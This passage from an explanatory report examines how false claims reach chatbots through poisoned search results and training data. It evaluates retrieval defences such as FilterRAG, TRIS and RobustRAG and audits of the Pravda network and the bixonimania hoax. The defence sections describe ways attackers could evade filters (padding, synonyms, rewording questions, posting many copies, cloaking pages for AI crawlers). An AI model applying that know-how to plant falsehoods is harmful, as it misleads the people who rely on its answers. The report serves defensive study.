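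A brand name can also become a data void when its official website disappears. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, did not keep a separate website for it, but people kept searching for the name. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that ChatGPT then linked to copies of the old shop that took payments and delivered nothing. A spokeswoman for Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found the links, suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. That is unlikely because the official website had disappeared only that year. OpenAI responded by removing the sites from its search index, which also suggests that the links came from retrieval.

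## Defending retrieval and web search

Removing fake shops from a search index works only after someone has reported them. A service can defend against unreported pages by choosing its sources more strictly, checking the passages it retrieves, limiting the influence of any one passage, or declining to answer when it finds too little evidence.

### Choosing the sources

A search engine can rank pages by the website's reputation as well as by their relevance to the question. If someone asks which mineral waters help against kidney stones, a hospital's page should then rank above the Lindmoor post. But in a data void, such as a search for Lindmoor water by name, there may be no better page to rank above it.

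Attackers can also benefit from a good reputation by posting on someone else's website. Google states in its spam policies for web search that it generally presumes a page, even a new one, to be as good as the rest of its domain. Its site reputation policy is meant to stop outsiders from exploiting this by placing material on a site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, such as a casino advertisement on a medical website. Google may penalise such pages in most of the world. In the European Economic Area it may instead rank them separately from the host site, which also removes the advantage. However, the policy exempts forums, comment sections and press-release services, which are some of the easiest places for an attacker to post. Other rules still apply there, such as one against forum comments stuffed with promotional links.

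On 15 May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. The old definition, quoted by Search Engine Land, covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change introduced no new rules. Google said it wanted to clarify that the existing rules apply to all of Search, including the AI answers.

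The definition is about how a publisher tries to influence the answers, so a false page isn't necessarily spam. Germain's hot-dog page would probably count as spam, because he wrote it to manipulate AI answers. Someone who sincerely believed in the Lindmoor spring could publish an equally false page without breaking this rule. The policies also cover only Google Search, so a page that Google removes can still appear in a chatbot that uses another search engine.

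There is little evidence so far that the change has made a difference. After the new wording came out, India TV summarised a BBC investigation and reported that chatbots now sometimes add warnings, mark answers as uncertain or leave out doubtful websites. It gave no counts and didn't connect these improvements with Google's policy. It also reported that manipulators respond to better filters by moving to social media, influencers' posts and video. The campaign of false customer-service numbers was still active in September, four months after the change, though Google's AI was not its only target.

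Search Engine Journal argues that Google will find it hard to catch manipulation, because planted text can read like real advice and appear on pages that AI search already uses. It cites the 13-word recommendations that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested. When the researchers put the text on several pages, it reached 42% to 62% of the reports whose search had returned it, up from 38% to 51% with one page. An attacker who expects moderators to delete some comments can therefore post more of them.

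A service could exclude every site where anyone can post, but it would lose most of the sites that AI search cites most often. For many questions, such as whether a keyboard is comfortable, posts by ordinary users are also the best evidence available. The service could instead use forums for opinions but take telephone numbers only from a company's own website. Fraudsters would then have to imitate the website, which is easiest when the real one has disappeared, as with Russell & Bromley.

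### Checking each passage

Filters examine retrieved passages before the model reads them. Discarding text that reads unnaturally, which a program can measure as high perplexity, doesn't work well against planted text written by a language model, because such text is often more fluent than genuine web pages.

Edemacu and colleagues instead used their finding that PoisonedRAG's texts are unusually dense with words related to the question and the false answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage separately. It then looks for words in the passage that are similar in meaning to a word in the question or in that answer, and calculates

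$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{number of times those words occur in the passage}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}.$$

By default, it discards every passage with a density of 0.2 or more. Suppose the question is "Which water dissolves kidney stones?" and a passage reads "Lindmoor water dissolves kidney stones. Doctors recommend Lindmoor water for kidney stones." The related words occur nine times and the passage has eight different words, so its density is about 1.1. A long article in which the related words occur 15 times among 300 different words has a density of 0.05.

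A more elaborate filter came out in September 2026. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks on a set of 50 retrieved passages:

- The first converts the passages into embeddings with a different model from the retriever's, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest, since planted texts usually end up in small groups of their own.
- The second discards passages whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question, as the texts in many attacks do.
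- The third asks a language model for its own answer and discards passages that clearly contradict it, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

By default, the third check runs only when the other two disagree. The table shows how both filters performed against PoisonedRAG, with GPT-3.5 generating the answers.

| Filter and question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter | Correct answers, no attack or filter | Correct answers, attack and filter |
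|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilterRAG, Natural Questions | 88% | 3% | 83% | 76% |
| FilterRAG, HotpotQA | 94% | 8% | 91% | 88% |
| FilterRAG, MS-MARCO | 82% | 9% | 86% | 82% |
| TRIS, Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| TRIS, HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| TRIS, MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

Both filters stopped most of the attacks, but the systems using them still gave correct answers 2 to 16 percentage points less often than a system that nobody had attacked. This table can't be used to rank the two filters because the tests were so different. Edemacu and colleagues always gave their filter two planted passages and two genuine ones, and it passed at most two on to the model. A perfect filter would therefore always have had genuine passages left, whereas in a data void there may be none.

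How much FilterRAG reduces accuracy also depends on the model and the settings. With Llama 3 writing the answers, accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points. With GPT-4 writing the answers on MS-MARCO, lowering the density limit from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced attack success from 9% to 5%, but it also reduced correct answers from 84% to 62%. A strict limit is likely to remove short, direct answers first, including true ones such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", because they are so dense.

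An attacker who knows about the density limit could pad the text with unrelated words, though too much padding would make the text harder to retrieve. The attacker could also replace words with synonyms, so the filter compares meanings as well as spelling. When Edemacu and colleagues made it count only exact matches, attack success in the same test rose from 9% to 26%. They also trained a second version that considers several features of a text. It lost only 1 to 2 points with GPT-3.5, but its training examples imitated PoisonedRAG, and they tested neither version on any other attack.

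Most of TRIS's success came from the second check, which on its own cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. An attacker can easily weaken this defence by rewording the question at the start of the planted text. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried this, the retriever still selected almost all of the planted texts, and the second check removed almost none. The attack then succeeded on 32% of the questions, compared with 45% with no filter. When they ran the third check on every question, attack success fell to 15% and correct answers rose from 43% to 61%. But this added 16 to 19 seconds to each question, whereas the first two checks and generating the answer together took about a third of a second.

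TRIS also failed when the system retrieved five passages instead of 50, with the attack succeeding 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues explain that clustering is unreliable with so few passages. Another likely reason is that five planted texts can fill all five places, leaving no genuine passages to keep.

The third check depends on what the model already knows. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it made no judgement and kept every passage, so it would presumably keep the Lindmoor post too. On familiar subjects, an attacker could try to exploit the exception for genuine updates. Lu and colleagues' planted documents, which present a falsehood as a recent correction, seem well suited to this, but the TRIS experiments did not include them. If training had already taught the model the same falsehood, the check could discard the true passages and keep the planted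 ones.

RevPRAG, an earlier method that Tan and others proposed in 2024, looks for signs of planted text in the model's activations rather than in the passages themselves. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes its context. Edemacu and colleagues point out that RevPRAG requires access to the inside of the model. OpenAI could use it on its own models, but a company that pays to use them could not. This restriction would also make it harder for an attacker to find out which texts escape detection, although they could practise on a model whose weights are public.

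### Letting the passages vote

RobustRAG, which Xiang and others proposed in 2024, tries to make a few planted passages harmless without having to recognise them, as a filter must. In this approach, known as isolate-then-aggregate, the model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others. The system then combines the answers, for example by keeping only the keywords that occur in enough of them.

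A simple vote shows how it works. Edemacu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a system to say that HIV causes syphilis, not AIDS. Suppose the search returns five passages, two of them planted. When a model reads all five together, the planted ones can easily determine its answer, as they usually did in the PoisonedRAG tests. If the model answers from each passage separately and each answer counts as a vote, the planted ones can produce only two votes. The last column of the table shows the same procedure in a data void, where three of the passages are the attacker's posts about Lindmoor and the other two are general pages about kidney stones.

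| Passage | Which disease does HIV cause? | Does Lindmoor water dissolve kidney stones? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Syphilis (planted) | Yes (planted) |
| 2 | AIDS | Yes (planted) |
| 3 | AIDS | Yes (planted) |
| 4 | Syphilis (planted) | No answer |
| 5 | AIDS | No answer |
| Result | AIDS, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 0 |

If $g$ genuine passages lead to the right answer and $m$ planted ones to the same wrong answer, the vote comes out right when

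$$g > m.$$

Each planted passage gets only one vote, however fluent or persuasive it is. RobustRAG can therefore offer a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of planted passages, which FilterRAG and TRIS cannot. But the guarantee depends on $g$, which may be smaller than the number of genuine passages. If one of the three genuine passages about HIV described only how scientists discovered the virus, it would give no answer, and the vote would be tied at two each. For Lindmoor, $g$ is zero, so the attacker would have won with a single post.

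The system could require at least three votes before it accepts an answer. An attacker would then need three posts, which are cheap, since a Chinese marketing firm will publish 13 for $14. The system would also leave out true facts that appear on only one page, such as the opening hours of a small museum. Counting one vote per website would stop someone from filling the results with pages from a single blog, but not someone who posts on several platforms. It also wouldn't help when automated sites copy a false story from one another, as probably happened with the Google update that Perplexity described to Lily Ray.

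Answering from each passage separately is also unsuited to questions that require combining several passages. To say where a film's director was born, for example, a model may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. The HotpotQA dataset consists of questions like this.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG and got inconsistent results for how much it lowers accuracy. In the main experiment, with 100 questions from each dataset, the version that kept majority answers reduced attack success on HotpotQA to 1%, but only 5% of its answers were correct. In a smaller run with 30 questions, the same setting answered 53% correctly, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The best setting in that run let the attack succeed on 3% of HotpotQA questions and 7% of Natural Questions, with 67% and 37% of answers correct. Without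 any attack or defence, accuracy in the main experiment was 74% and 76%. RobustRAG also called the language model 31 to 36 times per question, which would be expensive for a service with millions of users.

### Abstention, warnings and citations

A service that can't find reliable evidence can decline to answer, as GPT-5 mini usually did in the *Needle-in-RAG* tests, though the tests don't show how many correct answers it lost by declining. Retrieving more passages generally made the models abstain less. On MS-MARCO, this often meant more answers that matched no planted claim, but those answers weren't necessarily correct.

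A warning is less disruptive than a refusal because the reader still gets the answer. A chatbot could write that its only source for the Lindmoor claim is one blog post, or that two sources disagree about a company's telephone number. Such warnings are still uncommon in some areas, including the shopping advice that Podqi tested.

If a service warns about claims with a single source, attackers could publish the claim on several sites. If it warns about disputed claims, they could plant pages that contradict a true statement, so that the service presents an established fact as uncertain. Readers might then stop believing the correct answer, even though the service had not given them a false one.

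Citations let readers check an answer, but few do. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Even checking the link may not help. The page behind the Lindmoor claim does say that the water dissolves kidney stones, so a reader who only compares the answer with its source will find they agree. The link is more useful for finding out who made the claim and whether anyone else supports it.

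A dishonest site could also show the AI a different page from the one the reader sees. Search specialists call this cloaking, and Google has long treated it as spam. Chen and colleagues found that the programs OpenAI and Anthropic use to download pages when answering a question identify themselves by name, so a server could recognise them and send them a special version. xAI's program presents itself as an ordinary browser, which makes cloaking harder. A service could detect cloaking by fetching the page again under a browser's name and comparing the two versions, or by showing the reader the passage the model used.

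It would also help if the services showed users when they fetched a page. None does, although Anthropic gives this information to developers who use its API. With a date, a reader could see that an answer came from yesterday's copy of a page that has since changed.

### After someone finds a false answer

Once someone notices a false answer, the operator of a retrieval system can delete the page behind it or block the source, whereas the developer of a poisoned model has to retrain it or try to train the falsehood away. A company can fix its internal assistant by correcting a file and updating the index. An AI search service can't delete someone else's page, but it can stop retrieving it. Blocking the entire website makes sense for a fake shop, but on Reddit the service would have to block the individual thread or comment.

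The operator first has to find the passage that caused a wrong answer, and a citation may point to the wrong one. *Needle-in-RAG* presents a method that reruns the answer with parts of the context hidden. During normal use, the system records each question, the exact passages in the context and the answer. When somebody reports an error, the method searches that record instead of the whole collection.

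The paper illustrates this with a system that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One passage in the context correctly says the capital is Canberra, another says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted one says Sydney is the capital. As a shortcut, the method first hides the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and runs the model again. If the answer stays the same, it hides up to five passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the false answer most. It then repeats the procedure with sentences and phrases in that passage, and finally halves the remaining text until it has a short span that still affects the answer.

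The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the span the method reported with the text the attacker had inserted. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when the two match exactly and falls if the method misses planted text or includes other text. Averaged over six models, the score ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. Older methods that flag whole passages scored at most 0.34, mainly because most of a flagged passage is harmless. Locating the planted text precisely lets an operator remove a false sentence and keep the rest of an otherwise useful document.

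An attacker could make tracing harder by planting the same claim in several passages, so that if the operator hides one, the others still support the false answer. To handle this, the method keeps earlier passages or phrases hidden and repeats the search, by default up to three times. It doesn't check whether a statement is true, so if a user wrongly reported "Canberra" as an error, it would trace the answer to the correct passage just as readily. Only the operator can use the method, because users have no record of the passages behind an answer, and keeping those records also means storing what people asked.

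AI search services reuse stored copies of pages, so correcting a page doesn't immediately correct their answers. Website owners can attach an instruction called Cache-Control to a page, which says how long others may reuse a copy. Chen and colleagues tried 19 versions of this instruction, and none affected OpenAI's or xAI's services. Anthropic's service began following the strictest version on their test pages during the study. On public websites with the same setting, however, only 42% of its answers followed the instruction, and the rest came from copies at least a day old. None of the three companies' API fetchers checked with the test servers whether a page had changed since the last visit, which is the usual way to avoid downloading an unchanged page again.

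The way an owner makes the correction can delay it further. None of the three services read text that a page adds with JavaScript, so a correction notice inserted that way would not reach the model. Taking the page offline during the repair can also cause delays. After a test page returned an error and then recovered, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as the researchers checked, up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's service requested the page again after about 25 minutes, but in 70% of those trials its answer still quoted the old error.

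## Telling which route a false answer took

Outsiders have no record of which passages led to a false answer, but they can get some evidence of whether it came from training data or search by changing one thing at a time, such as the search setting or the model, and checking whether the answer changes.

### Tests an outsider can run

Asking the same model again with search switched off shows whether it can produce the false claim from its weights alone. But a model that repeats the claim did not necessarily learn it from planted text. It may be guessing, especially if the question assumes the claim is true or allows only a yes-or-no answer.

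To estimate the guessing, a tester can put the question to an older model whose training ended before anyone published the claim. Let $r_{\text{on}}$ and $r_{\text{off}}$ be the shares of answers that repeat the claim with search on and off, and $b$ the share for the older model with search off. Then, roughly,

$$\text{effect of training} \approx r_{\text{off}} - b, \qquad \text{effect of retrieval} \approx r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}}.$$

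Suppose a chatbot recommends Lindmoor water in 40 of 100 answers with search and in 10 without, and the older model does so in 8. Retrieval then accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the difference between 10 and 8 could easily be chance. Retrieval can also lower the rate, when a search turns up a page that corrects the model. The older model provides only an approximate baseline, because it may be more or less likely than the newer one to agree with a loaded question.

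| Test | What a clear result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switch search off | The weights can produce the claim | Whether the model learned it or guessed it, and from which text |
| Compare the claim's date with the training cutoff | A claim newer than the cutoff probably came from retrieval | An older claim could have come by either route |
| Change or remove the page | If the answers follow, the service was reading the page | If they don't, the cause may be a stored copy, another website or the weights |
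| Plant a unique, harmless marker | The answer goes back to that page or a copy of it | The route, unless search is off or the date rules out training |
| Search an open training corpus | Models trained on the corpus could have learned the text | Whether they did |
| Repeat the question | How often the false answer occurs | The route |

Markers work very well for retrieval, as Liu and colleagues showed with invented details and Chen and colleagues showed with codes. They work less well for training, because a model rarely memorises a string it has seen only once. DFRLab found something like a natural marker when it tested Llama 3.1 without search. Given the name of a company from an archived press release, the model supplied the company's phone number and web address. The model could not have guessed the phone number, so it must have learned it in training, though perhaps from a different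 page.

A search of the training corpus can rule out a page as the source of a false answer more firmly than it can show that the page had an effect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered domains under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network, out of its training data. If that model repeated one of the network's claims with search off, the claim probably didn't come from the network's own pages, but it could have come from a copy on another website.

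Repeating the question measures how stable an answer is. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the same 13 questions to several separate sessions of each chatbot and compared the sessions in pairs. Their measure, the Hamming loss, is the share of questions on which two sessions differ:

$$H = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{i=1}^{13} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq y_i'],$$

where $y_i$ and $y_i'$ record whether each session's answer to question $i$ supported the false claim. The average was 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or about two questions in 13, and 0.03 to 0.04 for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok. Someone who asked Gemini only once could easily have missed a false answer or taken a rare one for its usual reply. But the variation says nothing about the route, since a model with fixed weights also varies its wording and conclusions from one attempt to the next.

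### What a citation can show

A link to a real page is good evidence that the service retrieved the page, because model weights don't reliably store web addresses. It is weaker evidence that the page caused the claim. If a model had learned in training the false claim that Lindmoor water dissolves kidney stones, and a search then returned the Lindmoor post, the answer would cite the post even though the model would have made the claim anyway. Only a comparison with search off, or with that page hidden, can show whether the page caused the claim.

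A chatbot may also cite a page to reject it. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 responses linked to Pravda sites, but only four used the links to support a false claim. A missing link doesn't indicate that a false answer came from training, because services often don't link to pages they have read.

### The Pravda network and the term "LLM grooming"

The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels on many nearly identical websites, using automatic translation. VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign information operations, exposed it in February 2024 as part of a larger system it called Portal Kombat.

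The term "LLM grooming" comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, published on 26 February 2025. The group, which studies disinformation, asked why a pro-Russia network would run websites that hardly anyone read. The network's US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels the group counted had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and the Chinese version misspelled BRICS as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling. The group concluded that the most likely audience was the crawlers behind search engines and the programs that collect text for training language models.

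It also offered two other motives, which could operate alongside the first. The network might want to saturate the internet with its views, or to show people the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim more believable. A badly made website with few visitors is also what you would expect from contractors paid by the article. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

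The group's argument from timing is weaker. The group notes that the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in the same report dates the network's founding to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The two dates may refer to different sets of sites. If the operation did begin in early 2022, chatbots can't have been the original reason for it, though they could have become one later.

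The most widely repeated number in the report is 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers counted what ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours, found an average of 213.4 articles per site, and extrapolated. The estimate is very rough, because one Serbian-language site produced 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample. It may well be too low, because the sample left out the US site, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The sample dates from January and February 2025, so the figure is a yearly rate, though later accounts, including *TildeOpen LLM*, present it as a count for 2024. Many of the articles are copies or translations of one another, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how thoroughly developers remove duplicates.

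The report defines grooming broadly enough to include search, but calls it a covert way of infiltrating training datasets. In its press release, the American Sunlight Project mentioned only training data. Other writers then used the term for different mechanisms. Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming as a form of data poisoning and contrast it with data voids. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, describes it as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. The same result can therefore be evidence against grooming in Alyukov and colleagues' sense and evidence for it in ISD's.

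### NewsGuard's audit

The best-known figure for the hypothesis comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time.

The audit used 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The German broadcaster DW reports that the researchers put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for a text repeating it. This produced 450 responses. According to the AI Incident Database, 33.55% of the responses repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

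Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which describes seeding. They also wrote that it was flooding search results and web crawlers, which could also put its material into training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quoted the phrase about retrieved data under a headline about training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* stated as fact that developers had incorporated the material into training data, and cited NewsGuard's percentage in support. The percentage can't support that claim because it includes false answers regardless of how they arose.

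Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard's audit for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also say it used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

An earlier NewsGuard audit gives some idea of how much counting responses with warnings could matter. In 2024 the company tested 19 false narratives from a separate network of 167 websites run by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* reports that, of 570 responses, 152 presented the falsehood as true and 29 repeated it with a warning. NewsGuard counted both in its headline figure of 31.75%. Without the 29, the figure would have been 26.7%. If the Pravda audit had a similar proportion of responses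 with warnings, excluding those responses would lower its result but leave it far above zero.

The prompts that asked for a text repeating the claim are a larger problem. A chatbot that complies shows that it will write propaganda on demand. It could do so even if the claim appeared in neither its training data nor its search results, because the prompt supplies the claim.

The audit also lacks a comparison. NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims in the news generally, and they repeated the claims 30.9% of the time. The two tests used different claims and slightly different sets of chatbots, but the results are so close that the 33% may mostly reflect how these chatbots handled false claims of any origin. To isolate the network's influence, NewsGuard would have needed similar false claims that the network had not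 published. Even that would be difficult because the network copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeats one of its stories may have got it from the Russian broadcaster RT.

The citations are better evidence of retrieval. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, while two gave no sources for any answer. Some services were therefore very likely retrieving the network's pages. The two that gave no sources could have repeated the claims because of their weights, the wording of the prompts or an uncited search.

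Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that NewsGuard also cites Dougan, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". He was promoting his own work and ran a different network from Pravda, so his remark is evidence of what some Russian propagandists hope to do, but not of what Pravda achieved.

### Grooming or data voids

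On 22 April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard's report, Alyukov and colleagues put their 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question in English, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

Several things could explain the difference from NewsGuard's 33%. All the prompts here were plain questions, and none asked the chatbot to write propaganda. The two teams also tested different claims and chatbots and classified the answers by different rules. Because the averages cover different prompts, the lower figure doesn't disprove NewsGuard's, but it is probably closer to what someone asking an honest question would have encountered.

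The paper then argues that data voids, not grooming, explain the links to Pravda. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. If grooming had worked, chatbots would refer to Pravda sites in response to many kinds of prompt.
2. If data voids were responsible, the references would come mainly in response to prompts on obscure subjects.
3. The references came almost entirely in response to obscure prompts.
4. Data voids therefore explain the references better than grooming does.

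An appendix by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, has a table that counts the links to Pravda domains for each type of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Responses | Responses linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (Copilot 8, Grok 6) |
| Broad claims that the media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
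| Narrow claims matching Pravda articles | 5 | 160 | 20 (all Copilot) |

Links to Pravda appeared only in answers on narrow subjects, but this pattern rests on little data. Repeated answers to one question tend to be alike, and Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its responses to three of the questions. The 34 links are therefore better counted as five questions out of 13. If those five had been drawn at random, all of them would have been among the ten narrower questions about 20% of the time.

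An independent audit makes the pattern more credible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation, collected 300 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to questions in five languages. The questions covered broad, widely covered subjects such as peace talks and refugees. About 18% of the responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links in the whole set led to the Pravda network. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions and 24% of responses to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

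The argument's weak point is its assumption that successful grooming would produce references across all kinds of prompt. Poisoned training data could have a similarly broad effect, since a claim in the weights can affect an answer whether or not a search finds the page. But it would produce false statements rather than links to Pravda, so counting links is a poor way to detect it. Learned falsehoods, too, should be strongest on obscure subjects, where little other text contradicts them.

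The assumption is wrong for content seeding. A planted page does best where it has few competitors, so a successful seeding campaign would produce links mainly in response to obscure questions, which is what the researchers found. The data void explains why a page ranked high enough for Copilot to use it, but not who put the page there or why.

The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the operators published the pages to reach chatbots, $V$ the hypothesis that they had some other purpose and the pages merely happened to fill a void, and $E$ the finding that the links cluster on obscure subjects. Then

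$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(V \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(V)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid V)}.$$

Both hypotheses predict clustering about equally well, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the finding barely changes the odds.

Alyukov and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, acknowledging that someone can create a data void deliberately and that a campaign could target particular queries. They think this is unlikely here because a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is reasonable evidence against careful targeting. But an operation that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them, and its operators may know that. Bulk publication is therefore as consistent with the American Sunlight Project's hypothesis as with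 indifference to chatbots.

The researchers' conclusions are more cautious than their paper's title, which ends with the words "not manipulation". They call the study preliminary, note its small sample and narrow set of claims, and say they cannot fully exclude hallucination, in which a model makes up a claim without drawing on any source. They consider hallucination unlikely because the chatbots invented no web addresses and several chatbots supported the same false claims.

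### The false answers without a Pravda link

The argument about data voids concerns the 34 responses with links, but most of the false answers were not among them. Only four of the 21 responses that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini produced 14 of the 21, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its responses in each city, and never linked to Pravda.

The study doesn't show where Gemini's false answers came from. Gemini may have retrieved Pravda pages without showing them, since Maristany de las Casas found that it did not always link to the sources it mentioned. It may also have retrieved other pages with the same claims, learned the claims in training, or guessed. Repeating the test with search switched off would have narrowed down the possibilities.

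The links themselves almost certainly came from retrieval. One of the Pravda articles in the paper's bibliography, about a training ground with NATO officers near Odesa, is dated 17 March 2025, five weeks before the test, which is too recent for any of the models to have trained on it. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its responses about NATO facilities in Odesa. Microsoft had brought OpenAI's GPT-4o to Copilot in 2024, so Copilot and ChatGPT may have run on closely related models. Yet Copilot linked to Pravda 28 times and ChatGPT never did, which suggests the difference came from their search systems rather than their weights.

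Links can do harm even when the chatbot doesn't endorse the claim. Of the 30 responses that linked to Pravda without supporting its claim, ten said there were "conflicting reports". Only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Someone who read one of those ten responses might conclude that a made-up story was genuinely disputed.

Later retests can't easily show what happened in early 2025. In November 2025, Alena Radina tried some of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot for a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025). Both chatbots dismissed the claims that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social and that Azov fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and both linked to fact-checks. Radina calls the test anecdotal. Fact-checkers and NewsGuard had written about these claims by then, so a data void that existed in March might have closed by November.

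### Testing the weights alone

None of these three audits of commercial chatbots reports a comparison with search switched off. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions with default settings to see what ordinary users see. That is the right choice for estimating exposure, but it doesn't show whether a false answer came from training or from search. Maristany de las Casas says that limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

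DFRLab tested a Llama model on its weights alone, but the model predates most of the Pravda articles. DFRLab suggests that Pravda material may only now be entering the training data of capable open-weight models, because of the long delay between a crawl and a finished model. The suggestion is reasonable, and anyone with a recent open-weight model could check it.

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, audited four open-weight models that share a base model but were fine-tuned for different users, including Ukrainian and Russian speakers. They asked about ten contested wartime narratives, including the denial of atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

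These narratives are much more widespread than the Pravda network, so the result can't be traced to its pages. The result still matters for testing a model with search off, because if the answer depends on the language of the question, a tester who asks only in English could miss a falsehood that the model repeats in Russian. DFRLab expects the network's effect on training to be greater outside English, where developers have less text to train on.

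A convincing test would question two versions of the same open-weight model, one trained before a Pravda claim appeared and one after, in several languages and with search turned off. It would also need claims that the network published and RT did not, but the network writes little or nothing of its own, so the best candidates would be its errors, such as a distinctive mistranslation. A model might have picked up the spelling "BRIKS" from any automatic translation from Russian, but a rarer error could identify the network's pages as the source.

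### Bixonimania

An invented disease is a much better marker than a recycled news story. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much. Tangermann, citing a report in *Nature*, writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies of the condition to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review.

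The team left clear clues that the disease was fake. According to The New Daily's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* (2026), the studies named the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad among their backers. ChatGPT and Gemini still treated the disease as real, and chatbots were repeating it within weeks of its invention. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* presents the case as a sign that these systems accept medical information even when it is obviously wrong.

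Nobody had used the name before the fake studies, so an answer that repeats their details must come from them, directly or through a copy. An answer without those details is weaker evidence if the user asked what bixonimania is, because a model could make up a meaning from the sound of the word. If a user describes sore eyes after a day at the computer and the chatbot is the first to mention bixonimania, guessing is not a plausible explanation.

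The answers that appeared within weeks came too soon for training, so they almost certainly came from search. The hoax, which media accounts often correctly describe as a trick played on language models, first exposed their use of search results. Answers from 2025 or later could have come from training, search or both, because by then developers had had a year or more to collect the studies.

The hoax also reached the medical literature. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on nurse.org, reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the fake preprints as genuine sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. The citation alone doesn't show whether the researchers found the preprints through a chatbot, a search engine or a reference in another paper.

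### How seeded text could reach later training data

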